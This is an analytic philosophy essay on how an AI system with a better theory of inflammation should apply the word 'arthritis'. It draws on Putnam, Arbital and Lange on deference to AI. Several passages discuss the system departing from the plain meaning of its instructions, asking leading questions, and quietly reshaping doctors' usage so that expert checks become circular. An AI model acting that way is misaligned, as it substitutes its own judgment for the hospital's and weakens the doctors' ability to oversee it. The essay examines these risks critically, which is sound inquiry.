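Putnam relied on the best available theory to judge that Archimedes was wrong. If an AI system has the best theory of inflammation, the same reasoning seems to make it the judge of who has arthritis. Its standard samples would be the patients doctors had diagnosed with arthritis. It would find out what those patients have in common and apply "arthritis" to everyone who shares it. Putnam was writing about human scientists, so this too extends his view.

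The main attraction of this view is that the system would still be referring to the disease people asked it to cure, because it started from their samples and learned more about them rather than inventing a new category and using a human word for it.

But the samples have more than one thing in common. All 100 patients the doctors diagnosed have inflamed joints, while only 80 have mechanism A, so the samples fit the doctors' definition better than the system's. The system can reach its total of 95 only by assuming that the cause of a disease matters more than its location. Putnam thought that this sort of importance depends on people's interests.

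The 20 patients with mechanism B are also unlike the 10 fakes among the 1,000 pieces of metal. If someone cuts a fake in half, the experts will admit that they mislabeled it, but the rheumatologists can learn all about mechanism B and still say, without confusion, that these patients have arthritis. One patient in five has mechanism B, so there may be two kinds of arthritis, just as Putnam allowed that there could have been two kinds of water, and the system would be wrong to leave one out.

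### A demonstration for the doctors

The system could still convince the rheumatologists that its distinction between the mechanisms is real, without asking them to accept its theory first. A hospital could arrange a demonstration like the one Putnam imagined for Archimedes:

1. The rheumatologists select the 100 patients whom they would diagnose with arthritis. The system makes a sealed list of the 20 who will not respond to the drug that stops mechanism A.
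2. Doctors give the drug to all 100 patients, and colleagues who have not seen the list judge which of them have improved.
3. The rheumatologists open the list and compare it with the results.

If exactly those 20 patients fail to improve, luck is not a serious explanation, because the chance of picking the right 20 out of 100 at random is about one in 5 × 10²⁰. Real patients would not respond so neatly, but doctors could still tell whether the predictions were much better than chance without understanding either mechanism.

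A successful demonstration would give the doctors good reason to treat the 20 patients differently. It would not settle whether these patients have arthritis, because the doctors could conclude that there are two kinds. If the drug also helps the 15 patients with a muscle disease, they may have the same disease as the 80, but a shared treatment is not enough to show this. Aspirin relieves both headaches and sore knees, and nobody thinks these are one disease. The doctors would need further evidence that the underlying process is the same, and they would still have to decide whether the process or the joint matters more.

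The test is more decisive when the system fails it. Suppose patients with mechanisms A and B have the same symptoms and complications and respond the same way to every treatment, so that only the system's own measurements distinguish them. The rheumatologists would then have little reason to reclassify anyone, even if the system were usually right about other things. It seems reasonable to require the system to pass a test like this before its discovery changes how an instruction applies, although passing is not enough by itself.

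### The people who use the word, and what they want it for

A woman who wants a cure for her arthritis wants her hands to stop hurting, and the mechanism responsible matters little to her. A surgeon planning joint replacements also needs the list of 100. A company testing the drug should recruit from the 95 patients with mechanism A. None of them has to think the others' lists are wrong. On this view, the system should find out why the hospital gave the instruction and interpret "arthritis" accordingly.

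The view has precedents in Dupré's account of classification and in the way judges interpret words in statutes. Arbital's discussion of chimpanzees comes close to applying it to AI, since it treats how to rebind a goal as partly a question about what people value. In the example, the hospital presumably wanted to relieve painful joints, so the system should treat all 100 patients. The hospital would probably also want to know that the same drug could help 15 others.

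This is the most plausible account of what the instruction was for, but it gives the system a lot of freedom. Someone has to infer the purpose, and if that is left to the system, it can depart from the plain meaning of its instructions whenever it thinks the hospital wanted something else. It would also be relying on concepts such as pain and health, which it inherited from people just as it inherited the concept of arthritis. If it can make surprising discoveries about joints, it may also make them about pain.

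With some words, the classification cannot be separated from its purpose. If someone tells an AI system to protect people, whether chimpanzees count depends on how much chimpanzees matter, which is what is in doubt. By contrast, a hospital can decide what to do for patients with a muscle disease without settling whether they have arthritis.

### No settled answer, so the system asks

The rheumatologists may never have decided whether arthritis can occur in a muscle, because they had no reason to think about it. LaPorte thought that speakers in 1818 had likewise not settled whether whales were fish. If the rheumatologists never decided, the system should not claim to have discovered an answer. It can start treating the 80 patients whom everyone counts as having arthritis and ask about the other 35. It needs to ask only two questions, because those patients fall into two groups.

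An Arbital article on AI calls it an obvious thought that a system should ask its programmers when it is unsure how to reinterpret its goals. But the article adds that the system's idea of a programmer might have the same problem. If its instructions describe programmers as things made of basic carbon atoms, and it now believes there are no such atoms, it may conclude that it has no programmers to ask.

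A hospital's system is unlikely to lose track of its doctors in this way. It is more likely to ask a leading question. "Should I ignore 15 people who have the same disease in a muscle?" and "Should I spend the arthritis budget on other conditions?" could refer to the same patients and get opposite answers. The system also has to notice that it needs to ask. In the example, it can easily identify the 35 patients because it has compared two definitions, but it might miss an ambiguity that nobody had thought of. Arbital lists detecting such cases as a part of the problem that researchers may need to solve separately.

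Asking still requires choosing an authority, since the rheumatologists, the hospital's managers and the patients may give different answers. It is still the best policy when the system can wait, because asking takes little effort and a wrong guess could leave people untreated. Often the system can also avoid the disputed word. It can ask the hospital whether to treat the 15 muscle patients and report how many people in each of the three groups have recovered, without anyone deciding how many had arthritis.

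### When the AI's verdict should replace one's own reasons

Whoever makes the decision needs to know the facts about the two mechanisms, and in the example the system knows them best. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025) asks how much weight people should give to such a system. He considers a view he calls AI preemptionism, which holds that if a system is reliably better than you at answering questions in some field, its verdict should replace your own reasons instead of being added to them.

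The argument for this view is based on track records. Suppose a system correctly identifies a patient's mechanism 95 percent of the time, a doctor does so 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 23 percent of patients, and the system will be right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. The doctor will be right 95 percent of the time if she always follows the system, but only 87.5 percent of the time if she follows her own judgment in a random half of the disagreements.

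Lange rejects preemptionism for three reasons. A system with an excellent record may seem infallible, so users may assume that it has considered everything they know. If a system shapes most of what people read, they may be unable to tell when it is misleading them. And a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained verdict understands less than she did before.

He proposes that a system's verdict should count as one strong reason among others. People should defer to a reliable system by default, but they should withhold deference in four situations:

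- The question is outside the field in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or makes the same errors repeatedly.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last condition explains how the doctor in the calculation could do better than the system alone. In 4 percent of cases she is right and the system is wrong. If she knows about an old injury that is missing from the patient's records, she may recognize one of these cases, and overriding the system will then improve her accuracy. She lowers her accuracy only when she overrides it without such a reason. In practice, Lange's view is fairly close to preemptionism, because on both views the doctor should accept the system's answer in ordinary cases.

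Lange thought that few systems in 2025 could meet his standards, which include ongoing reliability checks and a way for users to notice errors. AI systems that write proofs in Lean now come much closer, at least for the validity of those proofs. Medicine has no equally strict check, though a long series of predictions sealed before the outcomes are known would help.

His first condition matters most for the 115 patients. If the system has an excellent record of predicting which mechanism a patient has, the rheumatologists should believe its predictions about mechanisms, but that is not a record of deciding what "arthritis" covers. The system may also be very good at predicting which patients doctors will call arthritic, but that record comes from cases where the doctors had a settled opinion. If they have no settled opinion about the muscle patients, there have been no correct answers to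 test the system's predictions against.

### Experts who learned from the system

Most of these proposals rely on doctors who can check what the system does. The check becomes weaker if the doctors learned what they know from the system. Suppose three doctors examine a patient independently and each is right 80 percent of the time. When all three agree, they are right about 98.5 percent of the time. If all three instead repeat what a system that is right 95 percent of the time tells them, they always agree but are right only 95 percent of the time. Each doctor has become more accurate, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, and disagreement among them can no longer reveal a mistake.

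Lange adds that experts who always defer may lose the skills they need to recognize a system's mistakes. He hopes that his view will prevent this, since under it, experts must keep looking for reasons to disagree. That may be optimistic, because a doctor who finds such a reason only once or twice a year will not get much practice.

The system may also change what the doctors mean. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) argue that if Putnam and Burge were right that meaning depends on a community's practices, then a technology that takes part in those practices can change meaning. They cite an estimate that authors used language models on at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Their paper is mainly conceptual, and the estimate does not show that any medical word has changed its meaning. But a new use of "arthritis" could spread through text written this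 way. If a system writes many of the summaries doctors read, and always uses the word for mechanism A, doctors may start to use it that way without discussing the change.

The policy of following informed experts would then be circular. The system would ask rheumatologists whether the 15 muscle patients have arthritis, and they would say yes because they had adopted the system's usage. In time this might be the correct answer, because the word's meaning would have changed. But it would not show that the system had understood its original instruction, and the 20 patients with mechanism B would have been left out of the task without anyone deciding to exclude them.

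Mathematicians have a partial solution, since a person can sometimes check what a theorem says without following its proof. The proof of the weaker Riemann result is 199 pages long, but its Lean statement is nine lines and uses a standard definition of the zeta function, as Leech and colleagues point out. A mathematician can therefore read the statement and see whether it says what she thinks it should. A doctor can similarly compare the sealed list of patients with the trial results without having learned anything from the system.

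A hospital could also keep some rheumatologists from seeing the system's theory and summaries, and ask them to keep diagnosing patients as before. They would be worse than their colleagues at predicting who will respond to the drug, so the hospital should not let them choose treatments. But their diagnoses would show how doctors use "arthritis" without the system's help. The hospital would have to choose these doctors before the system began to teach the others, because afterward there might be nobody left who had learned the word only from people.
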